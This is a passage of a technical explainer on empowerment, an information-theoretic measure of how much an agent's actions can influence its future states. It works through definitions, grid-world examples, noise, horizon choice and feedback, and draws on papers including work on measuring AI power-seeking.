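# Empowerment as a measure of what an agent can reach

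## What is empowerment, and which intuition was it built to capture?

Empowerment measures, usually in bits, how much an agent's actions in a given situation could influence what the agent later senses. An agent here is anything that senses and acts, such as a bacterium, a person, a robot, or a program that plays board games. Three researchers at the University of Hertfordshire introduced the measure in 2005 to capture the familiar rule of thumb that, other things being equal, it is better to be in a situation that leaves more options.

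People keep their options open without much thought. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) asks whether it is better to own a corkscrew. Most people would say yes, even with no bottle in sight and without comparing their possible lives with and without one. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car, which has more empowerment with a full tank than with an empty one because it can bring about more outcomes. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) describes a goalkeeper who knows nothing about the penalty taker and stands in the middle of the goal, not yet knowing which way to dive.

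The founding papers started from the difficulty of designing utility functions, which score situations to tell a system which ones to prefer. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) objected that designers have to build and tweak these functions case by case, and translate each new task into the language of utilities. Living things partly avoid this problem through homeostasis, which holds quantities such as body temperature and blood sugar near a set level. The mechanism is general, but evolution had to determine separately, for different groups of organisms, which quantities it regulates.

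*Empowerment*, a companion paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv from the same year, adds an argument about evolution. One wrong action can kill an animal, and populations are small compared with the number of ways an animal might behave, so selection through death gives too little feedback to shape a good response to every situation. Klyubin and colleagues therefore guessed that there is a utility function that is local (an individual can work it out from its immediate surroundings and a limited stretch of time) and universal (the same function serves every species). Such a function would help individuals survive and give evolution a smoother slope to climb. The mathematics does not depend on this biological guess, and Salge and colleagues, reviewing the field eight years later, said that the work so far had not settled it.

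Sugar concentration matters to a bacterium, social rank to a chimpanzee and a bank balance to a person. Each is too specific to be a universal measure, but Klyubin and colleagues noticed that more of any of them means more options, such as places to move to, mates to choose from or things to buy. A cruder version of this idea comes from Othello, where players improved markedly once they learned to prefer positions with more "mobility", the number of moves open to a player. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) presents empowerment as mobility generalised to any creature with sensors and limbs.

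Counting an agent's possible actions doesn't measure its control, because different actions can lead to the same result and one action can lead to different results on different occasions. An agent whose hundred possible actions all lead to the same perceived outcome has no control, Klyubin and colleagues remark, whereas an agent that can reliably bring about either of two states it can tell apart has two futures to choose from.

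Empowerment also depends on what counts as a different result. Turning a page with the left hand or the right leaves the book open at the same place, but the two movements feel different. The 2005 definition distinguishes results by what the agent itself perceives. A neurosurgeon may see that a patient can make a certain neuron fire, but if the patient never perceives any consequence, that control adds nothing to the patient's empowerment.

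### States, actions and rewards

In the perception-action loop, an agent senses the world, acts to change it, and then senses the result. Machine learning usually models this loop as a Markov decision process (MDP), which *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines by five components: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a reward function and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state is assumed to depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier history.

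A policy specifies which action the agent takes in each state, or the probability of each action. A reward is a number the agent receives for the step it has just taken. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that works with these models, looks for the policy with the highest total reward over time. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes the usual way of calculating this total, which gives later rewards less weight. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward ten steps away is worth about 35 percent of the same reward now.

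Computing empowerment requires only the states, the actions and the transition probabilities, not knowledge of what the agent wants. A designer therefore doesn't have to specify a goal for each case. For the same reason, how empowerment relates to any particular goal is an open question.

### From information to empowerment

The definition of empowerment uses entropy, a quantity from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. The entropy of a variable Y, written H(Y), measures how uncertain its value is before anyone looks at it. Flipping a fair coin has an entropy of one bit, while flipping a coin with two heads has an entropy of zero.

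Mutual information says how many bits knowing one variable tells you, on average, about another. It equals the uncertainty about the second variable minus the uncertainty that remains after learning the first:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

If X is a message sent over a noisy telephone line and Y is what comes out, the mutual information I(X; Y) is the amount of the message that gets through. That amount depends on both the line and how often people send each message. Channel capacity is the highest mutual information over all probability distributions of the input, so it depends only on the line.

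Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv treated the agent's body and surroundings as such a line. The agent "sends" a sequence of actions, the world garbles it more or less, and the agent "receives" a sensor reading some steps later. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel:

Eₙ(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; Sₙ | s)

In this formula, s is the agent's starting state, and n is the horizon, the number of steps after which the formula measures the effect of the actions. A is a sequence of n actions, treated as one random choice. With five possible moves and a horizon of three, A ranges over 125 sequences. Sₙ is the sensed state after the last action, which is the same as the state of the world if the sensors show everything. The function p(a) assigns a probability to each sequence, and "max" means taking the largest result over all such functions. In the original version, the agent chooses the whole sequence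 in advance, without looking at its sensors along the way.

The "given s" matters because an action's effect can depend on the starting state. Suppose a switch toggles a lamp. If the lamp is off, pressing the switch turns it on and not pressing keeps it off, so the agent controls the lamp completely and has one bit of empowerment. If the lamp is on, the effects swap, and the agent again has one bit. But if we average over both starting states, with the lamp equally likely to be on or off, the action carries no information about whether the lamp ends up lit. The general formula in the 2005 papers leaves out the starting state. Only the state-specific version, which Klyubin and colleagues set out in 2008, can rank situations.

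The mutual information between actions and outcomes is one term minus another. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) interprets the first term as the diversity of states the agent could bring about and the second as the unpredictability of the result once it has acted. Suppose an agent has two buttons and each produces heads or tails with equal chance. The outcomes vary by one bit, but knowing which button the agent pressed still leaves one bit of uncertainty, so the agent's empowerment is zero.

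Mutual information is symmetric, so it cannot by itself distinguish influence from coincidence. If a person picks up an umbrella whenever the sky darkens, carrying the umbrella will be correlated with rain half an hour later, though it does nothing to the weather. Klyubin and colleagues exclude such cases by calculating empowerment as if an independent random source, and not the agent's response to what it senses, picked the actions. Any correlation between actions and later sensor readings must then come from the actions' effects on the world.

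### Why the definition takes a maximum

Jung and colleagues use a simple arithmetic example to show what goes wrong when the mutual information is computed with every action equally likely. Using one fixed way of acting would be simpler than searching over all of them, and equal probabilities look like a neutral default.

An agent has 100 actions. In its present state 99 of them lead to state 1, and the remaining one leads to state 2. Nothing is random, so no uncertainty remains once the action is known, and the mutual information is simply the entropy of the outcome. If the agent picks uniformly, state 1 comes up with probability 0.99 and state 2 with probability 0.01, which gives

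−0.99 ln 0.99 − 0.01 ln 0.01 ≈ 0.056 nats

(A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits.) That is close to zero, the score of an agent whose actions all do the same thing, even though this agent can choose between two different futures with complete certainty. If the probabilities can vary, the best choice is to put one half on the odd action and share the other half among the 99 in any way. Both outcomes then become equally likely, and the mutual information rises to ln 2, about 0.69 nats, or exactly one bit, which is the most that two outcomes can carry.

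The uniform figure also changes when it shouldn't. If the agent gains another 9,900 actions that lead to state 1, the figure drops to about 0.001 nats, although the agent has lost nothing. The capacity stays at one bit because the maximisation in effect treats the redundant actions as a single action, which avoids the problem with counting moves.

Duplicates like these arise on their own as soon as the horizon grows. Jung and colleagues give an example with three states and two actions. In state 2, each action has a distinct outcome, while state 3 is a dead end where both actions have the same result. To make the empowerment values easier to read, they convert them into an effective number of outcomes, where 1 means the agent has no influence and 2 means it can reliably choose between two outcomes. They report the following values for state 2:

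| Horizon | Uniform choice of actions | Maximising choice (empowerment) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 2 | 2 |
| 2 steps | 1.75 | 2 |
| 3 steps | 1.45 | 2 |
| 4 steps | 1.26 | 2 |
| 5 steps | 1.14 | 2 |

Over five steps the agent can choose from 32 action sequences, and the figures for uniformly random choice match a world in which all but one of them end in the dead end. An agent that chose at random would almost certainly get stuck there, but one that chose carefully could still decide whether to end up there. Empowerment reflects that control because it is the maximum over all ways of choosing among the sequences.

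Finding the maximum requires an algorithm, usually one that Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto published independently in 1972. It starts from some distribution over the actions, often the uniform one, and measures how much each action's results differ from the average result. It then raises the probability of the actions that differ most, lowers the probability of the others, and repeats until the value settles. In the 100-action example, one round is enough to raise the odd action's probability from 0.01 to one half, and the other 99 actions share the other half.

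Taking the maximum assumes that the agent knows exactly what its actions do. Someone facing a hundred unlabelled buttons, one of which opens the door, has one bit of empowerment even if they would never find the right button. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, count this among the measure's faults as a description of people, whose rationality is limited.

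The maximising distribution is a way to score the agent's state, not a forecast or a recommendation that the agent press the odd button half the time. The 2005 papers do describe it as the distribution an agent should follow to get the most information into its sensors, but that is advice for an agent that aims to send information, and almost no agent does. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) apply the measure to a person working alongside a machine. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, they call the maximiser "a device for scoring the state" and deny that it models what the person will do. Klyubin and colleagues made much the same point in 2008 when they described measuring empowerment by removing the agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" that remains, which is the body and what it could do.

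Even an agent built to seek empowerment does not choose its actions from the maximising distribution. *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search* (2018) describes the simplest such agent, which computes the empowerment of every state it could move to next and takes the action that leads to the highest. Suppose that in the 100-action example, state 2 is a dead end and state 1 opens onto a wide field. The agent would never press the odd button, even though the maximising distribution gives that button a probability of one half.

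### Three things "able to reach any state" could mean

Empowerment is often summarized as "keep your options open", the phrase Klyubin and colleagues used in 2005. This makes it easy to read empowerment as a measure of how close an agent comes to being able to reach any state it likes. That phrase can mean at least three things, and researchers switch between them.

The intuition can be about how many states an agent can reach. In *Goal-Directed Empowerment*, Catenacci Volpi and Polani summarize empowerment as the number of future options an agent has and can perceive. The natural set to count here is the agent's possible reach, the set of states that some course of action reaches with a probability above zero. In a world without chance, empowerment is the logarithm of a count of this kind, which is probably why this summary has lasted.

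A measure of what an agent can reach can also consider how reliably the agent can get to each state. The 2005 remark about two distinguishable futures already uses the word "reliably", and the tree-search paper likewise says that a highly empowered agent can reliably bring about many different sensor states. The strictest version counts only states the agent can reach with certainty. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a thesis on how to measure and limit an agent's power, defines the set of states an agent can reach with probability 1 in exactly t steps. Without the fixed number of steps, this becomes the agent's reliable reach, the set of states that some course of action is certain to reach.

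Possible reach and reliable reach can differ when outcomes depend on chance. If an agent's only action is to pull a lever that sends it to one of a hundred rooms at random, its possible reach is all hundred rooms, its reliable reach is empty, and its empowerment is zero because it has only one action. If the agent instead chooses between two doors, each of which always opens onto its own room, its possible and reliable reach are both two rooms, and its empowerment is one bit. Heitzig and Potham include the corresponding preference in their own measure of human power, as an axiom that a person who can choose between two certain outcomes should count as more powerful than one who can choose between two coin tosses. In most real situations, outcomes are likely but not certain, and neither set contains all the information one would want.

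The phrase can also mean how well the agent could do at whatever goal it receives. This may be the most natural reading of the original motivation, since Klyubin and colleagues wrote of situations where "one could do many different things if one wanted to". People value a corkscrew, for example, for the bottles they may some day want to open. Salge and colleagues hypothesized that seeking empowerment helps with a wide range of later tasks. But the formula contains no wants or goals. Heitzig and Potham complain that the quantity "lacks a clear interpretation" in terms of the capability to attain goals, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues start their paper from the same gap.

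Suppose one panel has 128 buttons, each of which turns a lamp a different colour, and another has two buttons, one that delivers food and one that does nothing. The first panel gives seven bits of empowerment and the second gives one. An agent that might some day need any of the colours is better off at the first panel, but a hungry agent should go to the second. Empowerment doesn't distinguish these cases, because doing so requires an assumption about which goals are likely to come up.

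## When does empowerment count the states an agent can reach?

In a world with finitely many states, where every action has one definite result, an agent's n-step empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states it could be in after n steps. Salge and colleagues derived this from the definition in 2013, and Ji, Levine and colleagues restate it with a full proof in *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026).

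The proof is short. Fix the starting state s, and let R be the set of states that some sequence of n actions leads to. Without chance, the sequence determines the end state, so the mutual information is simply the entropy of the end state:

I(A; Sₙ | s) = H(Sₙ | s)

The agent therefore scores highest by making its end state as unpredictable as possible to someone who doesn't know its choice. There is a limit to that. Entropy is the average of log₂(1/p) over the possible values, and because the logarithm curve bends downwards, an average of logarithms never exceeds the logarithm of the average. For k possible values this gives

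Σ p log₂(1/p) ≤ log₂ Σ p·(1/p) = log₂ k

So empowerment is at most log₂ |R|, where |R| is the number of states in R. To attain that limit, pick one sequence for each state in R, give the chosen sequences equal probability and ignore all the others. Every state in R then comes up equally often, and

Eₙ(s) = log₂ |R|

A published score then converts back into a number of reachable places. Salge and colleagues describe the first empowerment experiment, in which an agent in a maze of 10 by 10 cells can step in four directions or stay put. The five-step values range from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, so the agent can reach 11 cells from the worst starting points and 46 from the best. Without walls, it could reach 61.

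The result holds only in a finite world. Jung and colleagues point out that when positions and speeds vary continuously, every action usually leads to a slightly different state. Without noise, every situation then gets the maximum score, because counting the outcomes just counts the actions.

The count also requires a starting state that includes everything the outcome depends on. In *Prediction and Empowerment*, Csaky (2026) proves the result for a starting state that includes any random events still to come, and warns that it fails for one that includes only the physical state. For example, the switch that toggles a lamp gives the agent one bit of empowerment if the lamp's starting state is fixed, and none if that state is left to chance.

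Counting end states also makes it possible to estimate empowerment over long horizons, where there are too many action sequences to check. In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) randomly sampled action sequences for an agent in a simulated block world and counted the different end states. One visit is enough to count a state, because the same sequence will always lead there again. The estimate can be slow to converge. If nine of ten end states each have a 1% chance of being reached by a random sequence, their formula predicts that 100 samples will find about 6.7 of the ten. The true empowerment is still log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, because an agent that knows the right sequence can reach a rare state as reliably as a common one.

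### Counting cells on a small grid

An agent in a room of 5 by 5 cells can move one cell north, south, east or west, or stay where it is. A move into a wall leaves it in place. The table gives the number of cells the agent can reach from three positions, with the empowerment in bits.

| Steps | Action sequences | Centre | Middle of an edge | Corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 (2.32) | 4 (2.00) | 3 (1.58) |
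| 2 | 25 | 13 (3.70) | 9 (3.17) | 6 (2.58) |
| 4 | 625 | 25 (4.64) | 19 (4.25) | 15 (3.91) |
| 6 | 15,625 | 25 (4.64) | 25 (4.64) | 22 (4.46) |
| 8 | 390,625 | 25 (4.64) | 25 (4.64) | 25 (4.64) |

At two steps, empowerment is more than one bit higher in the centre than in the corner, because the agent can reach over twice as many cells from the centre. At eight steps, the agent can reach every cell from anywhere in the room, so every cell scores log₂ 25. Salge and colleagues likewise expect every cell of a 100-cell maze to score log 100 at a horizon of 100 steps, so that empowerment no longer gives the agent any reason to prefer one cell to another.

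An agent in this room can eventually reach any cell, wherever it starts. The differences in empowerment at two and four steps therefore reflect how soon it can reach other cells. They depend on the choice of horizon, which *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) criticises as arbitrary.

If some moves are irreversible, empowerment can reflect whether a state is reachable at all. For example, suppose the room has a trapdoor that drops the agent into a sealed cellar of nine cells. At a long enough horizon, an agent in the room can choose among 34 cells and has 5.09 bits of empowerment, while an agent in the cellar has 3.17 bits. Lengthening the horizon further does not close that gap.

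The "stay" action matters too, because empowerment depends on the agent's state after exactly n steps. An agent that can stay put can reach a state early and still be there at step n. Without "stay", an agent starting at the centre could be in only nine cells after two steps. These would not include the four neighbouring cells, even though each is only one step away.

### What the count leaves out

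The number of reachable states doesn't depend on which states they are. Suppose an agent can reach 100 rooms and only one of them contains food. Locking any one of the rooms, including the one with food, lowers the agent's empowerment by log₂(100/99), about 0.014 bit. Locking the food room and opening two other locked rooms without food raises its empowerment, because it can now reach 101 rooms.

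The loss looks so small partly because of the logarithm. Going from two reachable states to one lowers empowerment by one bit, and so does going from 100 to 50. Losing a single option therefore matters a lot when an agent has few left and very little when it has many. This suits avoiding dead ends, since the score falls steeply when an agent is nearly trapped, but it doesn't protect a particular state that someone needs.

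Salge and colleagues acknowledge that an algorithm that maximises empowerment will not seek out a goal state with low empowerment, and that this is a clear reason not to use the measure for some tasks. In the 5-by-5 room with a two-step horizon, a robot that maximises empowerment would settle at the centre even if its charger stood in a corner. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove by construction that one situation can score higher than another by any amount and still put every goal out of reach.

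The count also does not depend on how different the states are. Without noise, two action sequences that end in neighbouring cells add as much to it as two that end at opposite sides of a building. Salge and colleagues report that a little noise helps when an algorithm has to select a limited set of sequences. The noise makes neighbouring end points overlap, so the algorithm favours sequences that end further apart.

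### When actions can fail

Noise also separates possible reach from reliable reach, as with the lever that leads to a random room. If each of the five actions moves the agent to one of the 25 cells at random, every cell is in possible reach, but empowerment is 4.64 − 4.64 = 0. In this world, seeing the agent reach a state once no longer shows that it can get there reliably, so the sampling shortcut fails.

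Most cases lie between full control and none. Take an agent with two possible outcomes, one of which it can have for certain. The other is harder, and the best available action produces it half the time and the easy outcome otherwise. Let q be the probability of choosing that action. The hard outcome then occurs with probability q/2. Writing h(x) for the entropy of an event with probability x, the mutual information is

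h(q/2) − q

We subtract q because one full bit of uncertainty remains when the agent takes the uncertain action, and none remains otherwise. The expression is largest at q = 2/5. The hard outcome then occurs one time in five, so the entropy of the outcome is 0.722 bit. Subtracting 0.4 leaves 0.322 bit, or exactly log₂(5/4). Jung and colleagues' effective number of outcomes is therefore 1.25, although two outcomes are possible.

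The same calculation for a success rate r gives a capacity of log₂(1 + r(1 − r)^((1−r)/r)).

| Best chance of the hard outcome | States in possible reach | States in reliable reach | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 99% | 2 | 1 | 0.96 |
| 90% | 2 | 1 | 0.76 |
| 50% | 2 | 1 | 0.32 |
| 10% | 2 | 1 | 0.05 |

Possible reach is the same in every row, and reliable reach changes only between 100 and 99 percent. Empowerment declines smoothly, which is an advantage over both counts when actions usually work but sometimes fail.

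However, an agent can gain empowerment from an action without controlling which state that action leads to. If "stay" is made dependable again in the room where actions scatter the agent, the agent can choose between remaining where it is and landing in a random cell, which will be a different cell 24 times in 25. The formula gives 0.88 bit, nearly as much as a perfect choice between two cells. The agent controls whether it stays or goes elsewhere, but not which other cell it reaches.

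Unreliable options can also give an agent less empowerment than a smaller number of reliable ones. An agent that can reach either of two outcomes with certainty has one bit of empowerment. Suppose another agent can aim at three outcomes, and each miss lands on one of the other two at random. It must hit its target about 90 percent of the time to match the first agent, and at 70 percent it has only 0.40 bit. Ji and colleagues give a similar example, in which a starting point with two easily distinguished destinations has more empowerment than one with three destinations where the agent often slips and ends up at the wrong one.

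Noise can make empowerment much lower than a count of reachable states would suggest, as simulations by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show. They generated 50,000 states, each with eight actions and five outcomes, and drew the probabilities for each action at random. Practically every action could lead to every outcome, so a count of possible outcomes would give each state log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. Average empowerment was 0.585 bits, about a quarter of that. These simulated worlds have no structure, so the figure illustrates the effect of noise and is not an estimate for any real environment.

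### Bounds that hold with or without noise

The deterministic result is a special case of a pair of bounds. Here both kinds of reach refer to the state at step n and to action sequences chosen in advance, although an agent that can react along the way may have a larger reliable reach. If at least one state is in reliable reach, then

log₂(states in reliable reach) ≤ Eₙ(s) ≤ log₂(states in possible reach)

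The lower bound uses the same construction as before, which picks one sequence certain to reach each reliable state and makes the chosen sequences equally likely. The upper bound holds because mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the end state, which can't exceed the logarithm of the number of states that might occur. Without chance, the two sets are the same, so the bounds are equal and empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states in either set. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* states this deterministic result with the set of certain states, while Salge and colleagues use the set of reachable states.

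Because of the upper bound, an agent with E bits of empowerment has at least 2^E states in possible reach, so three bits guarantee at least eight. An agent can also have 2^E states in possible reach without having E bits, as the scattering room demonstrates. E bits don't guarantee any states in reliable reach. Suppose an agent in the 25-cell room can aim at any cell and hits it 99 percent of the time, with misses spread evenly over the other cells. Its reliable reach is empty even though it has 4.52 of a possible 4.64 bits.

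Only at the very top does the score settle the matter. *Empowerment equals the logarithm of the number of all states exactly when every state is in reliable reach at the horizon.* One direction follows from the lower bound. For the other, suppose that the maximum is log₂ N in a world of N states. Since

I(A; Sₙ | s) = H(Sₙ | s) − H(Sₙ | A, s)

and the first term can't exceed log₂ N, it must equal log₂ N and the second must be zero. The first condition means that all N states occur equally often. The second means that each sequence the agent uses has a definite result. Every state is therefore the certain result of some sequence.

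The n-step measure can reach the ceiling of log₂ N, but the version Ji and colleagues mostly work with cannot. Their version uses the agent's state at a random time, with earlier times more likely. There is always some chance that the agent hasn't yet left its starting state at that time, so it can't make any other state certain, and the score stays below log₂ N however capable the agent is.

Below the ceiling, one can conclude that at least one state is not in reliable reach at the horizon. The score doesn't reveal which state, how many there are, or whether they are impossible or merely uncertain. Csaky treats the distance between the capacity and the logarithm of the number of possible outcomes as a quantity of its own, the control that the agent still lacks. The same shortfall can have very different causes. Here are three agents in a world with four states, each with one bit of empowerment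 out of a possible two:

| Agent | What its actions do | Best chance of reaching each state |
|---|---|---|
| Two doors | Two actions, each with its own certain result | 100%, 100%, 0%, 0% |
| Drift | Four actions, each leading to its target or to the next state round a circle, with equal chance | 50% for each |
| Imperfect aim | Four actions, each hitting its target about 81% of the time and otherwise any of the other three | 81% for each |

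All three agents have the same empowerment, but a person could have good reason to prefer one over another. Someone who needs to reach one particular state, and doesn't yet know which, would much prefer the agent with imperfect aim. The two doors would be the better choice for someone who needs a guarantee and knows that one of them leads to the right place.

### One attempt or many

Shannon's theory gives channel capacity an exact meaning, but as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note, that meaning applies to coding over repeated uses of a channel, in the limit of many uses. A channel with a capacity of 0.32 bit per use can carry a message of almost 320 bits over 1,000 uses with little risk of error, provided that the code spreads the message over all the uses and the receiver decodes them together. This works because the code has enough redundancy to allow for the transmissions that fail.

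An agent that acts only once can't use such a code. In the example above, someone with a single attempt at the hard outcome has a 50% chance of getting it. To try again, they would have to return to the same starting state, which may not be possible after a fall or a bad investment. Even with repeated attempts, the code only helps a receiver work out the intended message when many individual uses went wrong. It doesn't get a person who ended up in the wrong place to the right one.

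In a deterministic world the distinction disappears, because Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' coding statement becomes a count of the outcomes the agent can choose without error. The distinction can partly disappear in a noisy world too. The drifting agent can't be sure of reaching any single state, but if it uses only two opposite actions, it can choose between two neighbouring pairs of states with certainty. The agent with imperfect aim is the best of the three at hitting a named target, but any of its actions can lead to any state, so it can't guarantee any outcome in a single attempt.

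Empowerment does constrain a single attempt on average. For each state, take the best chance that any action sequence gives of reaching it, and add these chances up over all states. The sum is at least 2^E. To see why, write M(s′) for the best chance of reaching state s′ and p(s′) for how often s′ occurs under the maximising distribution. No sequence reaches s′ with a probability above M(s′), so

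E ≤ Σ p(s′) log₂(M(s′)/p(s′)) ≤ log₂ Σ M(s′)

where the last step again uses the fact that an average of logarithms can't exceed the logarithm of the average. With one bit and four states, the best chances must add up to at least two, an average of 50 percent. The two doors and the drifting agent both sit exactly at this minimum.

There is a matching limit from above. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use Fano's inequality, a standard result that relates error rates to information, to show how much capacity a given success rate requires. Applied to N states as equally likely targets, an average success rate of P, if it is no worse than guessing, requires at least

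log₂ N − h(P) − (1 − P) log₂(N − 1)

bits of empowerment. For four states and one bit, P can be at most about 81 percent, the rate of the agent with imperfect aim. One bit in a four-state world thus places the average best chance somewhere between 50 and 81 percent, and the agent with two doors meets that average with two states it can never reach.

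## How do the horizon, feedback and the sensors change the verdict?

An agent's empowerment can depend so strongly on the horizon that no single number describes its situation. In an appendix to *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, Turner and colleagues object that the choice of horizon does not depend on how much the agent discounts later rewards, and they describe small deterministic worlds where empowerment gives odd results. They use these cases to argue for their own measure, POWER, which is the best return an agent could get, averaged over many possible reward functions.

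In one of their worlds, empowerment alternates as the horizon grows and never converges. A hub with two spokes shows how this can happen. The agent starts at the hub and must move at every step. From the hub it can go to either spoke, and from a spoke it can only return to the hub. After one step it can be at either spoke, so it has one bit of empowerment. After two steps it is back at the hub whatever it did, so it has none. This pattern repeats, so empowerment is one bit at odd horizons and zero at even ones.

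An agent that starts at a spoke has the opposite pattern. A researcher would therefore conclude that the hub is better with a horizon of nine steps, but that a spoke is better with a horizon of ten.

The example depends on the agent having to move. If an agent in a deterministic world can always stay put, its score never falls as the horizon grows, and in a finite world the score eventually levels off. But a chess player can't skip a turn and an aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so the problem can also arise outside toy worlds.

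Two situations can also have equal empowerment at every horizon even though one offers more control. Suppose an agent travels through one of two stations, north or south, and then on to one of two towns, where it stays. In one version, the north station has a line only to the north town, and the south station only to the south town. In the other, each station has lines to both towns. In both versions, the agent can be at either station after one step and in either town after two or more, so its empowerment is one bit at every horizon.

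If there is a reward of one at the north station and another at the south town, the agent can collect both with the free lines but has to give one up with the tied lines. Turner and colleagues use rewards of this kind to show that empowerment doesn't measure whether the agent can choose its early and late outcomes independently.

### Testing the repairs

Ji and colleagues use a random reading time, which avoids the need to pick a horizon. The reading happens at step t, counted from zero, with probability (1 − g)gᵗ, where g is the discount factor, so the discount factor sets the timescale.

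At the hub, this cures the alternation. The clock stops while the agent is at a spoke with probability

(1 − g)(g + g³ + g⁵ + …) = g/(1 + g)

and in that case the state reveals one bit about what the agent chose. Otherwise the agent is at the hub, which reveals nothing. Its empowerment is therefore g/(1 + g) bits, or 0.47 bit at a discount factor of 0.9, and it approaches half a bit as g approaches one. The ranking settles too. A spoke has less empowerment than the hub at every discount factor between zero and one (0.33 bit at 0.9), because the agent has to return to the hub before it can choose anything.

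The random clock, however, gives both railways the same score, exactly g bits. With probability 1 − g, it stops before the agent has left. Otherwise the agent is at a station or in a town, and either one reveals at most one bit. Reading a single moment can't show whether the agent chose its station and its town separately, however one picks the moment.

Reading the whole trajectory can distinguish the tied railway from the free one. Klyubin and colleagues noted in 2005 that the information an agent injects into the world could be "smeared" over time, but they read the sensor at a single moment for simplicity. If we count every state along the way, the tied railway has two possible trajectories and the free one has four, so their empowerment is one bit and two bits respectively.

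This repair creates a new problem at the hub. The agent there makes a choice every second step, and the trajectory records all of them, so a window of 100 steps gives it 50 bits in a world with only three states. The score now counts routes rather than the places the agent can reach. In the 5-by-5 room, an agent starting at the centre can reach 13 cells in two steps, but it can take 25 paths to them. Dividing by the length of the window gives a rate that settles at half a bit per step for the hub, but it also brings back the tie between the railways, because one bit and two bits both approach zero when divided by a long enough window.

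Alternatively, Turner and colleagues suggest reading whole trajectories but considering only those that stationary policies produce. The stationary policies they use are deterministic, so each one always takes the same action in the same state. This leaves only two trajectories at the hub, always going left and always going right.

| What counts as the outcome | Hub | Tied railway | Free railway |
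|---|---|---|---|
| State at step n | 1 bit if n is odd, 0 if even | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| State at a random time (g = 0.9) | 0.47 bit | 0.90 bit | 0.90 bit |
| Whole trajectory over T steps | T/2 bits, rounded up | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| Whole trajectory, stationary policies only | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 bits |

The trajectory rows assume a window of at least two steps. Only the last version handles both cases, and it does so by ignoring some of what the agent can do, such as visiting the left spoke and then the right. The random clock seems the better choice for finding which states an agent can reach, because it keeps the outcome a state. Measuring combinations of outcomes requires the trajectory, but the score will then count detours as options.

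### Fixed plans and reacting policies

In the original definition, the agent fixes its plan in advance. Engineers call this an open-loop plan. A closed-loop policy lets each action depend on what the agent has sensed so far.

The difference matters when something random happens between one action and the next. Suppose a coin toss switches the toggle lamp from the first section on or off, and the agent can then press the switch or leave it alone. If the agent has to decide before the toss, it can't influence whether the lamp ends up lit, so its open-loop empowerment over the final state is zero. If the same agent in the same world can look at the lamp after the toss and then decide, it can choose with certainty whether the lamp ends up lit or dark, so its empowerment is one bit.

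Open-loop empowerment can understate what an agent that reacts to what it observes can reach. It doesn't understate this in a deterministic world if we read only the final state, because the agent can work out in advance everything it would see on the way. In 2013, Salge and colleagues expected feedback to make little difference in most noisy scenarios as well, while greatly increasing the computation needed.

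Influence is harder to measure when an agent reacts to what it senses, because its actions can then correlate with events they didn't cause, as carrying an umbrella does with rain. The 2005 definition of empowerment excludes these correlations by not allowing the agent to react, so a closed-loop version needs another way to exclude them.

Directed information, which James Massey defined in 1990, provides one. According to Abel and colleagues, the idea goes back to Hans Marko's 1973 theory of communication in both directions. For a sequence of actions A and a sequence of sensed states S, it is

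I(A → S) = Σₜ I(A₁, …, Aₜ; Sₜ | S₁, …, Sₜ₋₁)

with the starting state also given. At each step, the formula asks how much the actions so far tell us about the new state that the earlier states didn't already tell us. The umbrella tells us nothing about the rain that the dark sky didn't already tell us, so the directed information is zero. If the agent never reacts, all the communication goes from actions to states, and directed information equals ordinary mutual information.

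Capdepuy (2010), in *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*, used directed information to extend empowerment to agents that react. He also separated two benefits of knowing the state of the environment: it helps the agent recognise what its actions did and pick the right action. In the lamp example, an agent can have the first benefit without the second. If it presses at random without looking, and later sees a record of the lamp before and after, it can tell whether it pressed. Its actions have left one bit in the record, but it could not choose whether the lamp ended up lit.

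Ruiz-Serra and colleagues define closed-loop empowerment as the largest directed information from a person's actions to the whole trajectory, over all policies that react to the past. It is at least as large as both the open-loop score and the score for the final state alone. In a deterministic world, it equals the logarithm of the number of distinguishable trajectories. The agent that presses blindly would therefore score one bit, so a high score doesn't guarantee that an agent can select a particular final state.

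For that purpose, it is better to treat the choice of policy as the message. Ji and colleagues label each reacting policy, call it a skill, and measure how much information the label gives about the state the agent ends up in. In the lamp example, one skill ensures that the lamp is lit and the other ensures that it is dark, which gives one bit if we read the state after the press. Blind pressing gives zero. If we read the state at a fixed step, the bounds from the previous section still hold, with reach defined by policies instead of action sequences. The proof is the same with "policy" in place of "sequence".

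Learning algorithms also differ in whether they approximate open-loop or closed-loop empowerment. *Variational* methods use neural networks to approximate the mutual information. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* lists one such method by Mohamed and Rezende for the open-loop measure and two by Gregor and colleagues for the closed-loop measure.

### Crossing a windy bridge

How much feedback matters in practice depends on how unforgiving the environment is. Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025), in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, tested this in three small simulated worlds that they designed to bring out the difference. Their measure, process empowerment, is

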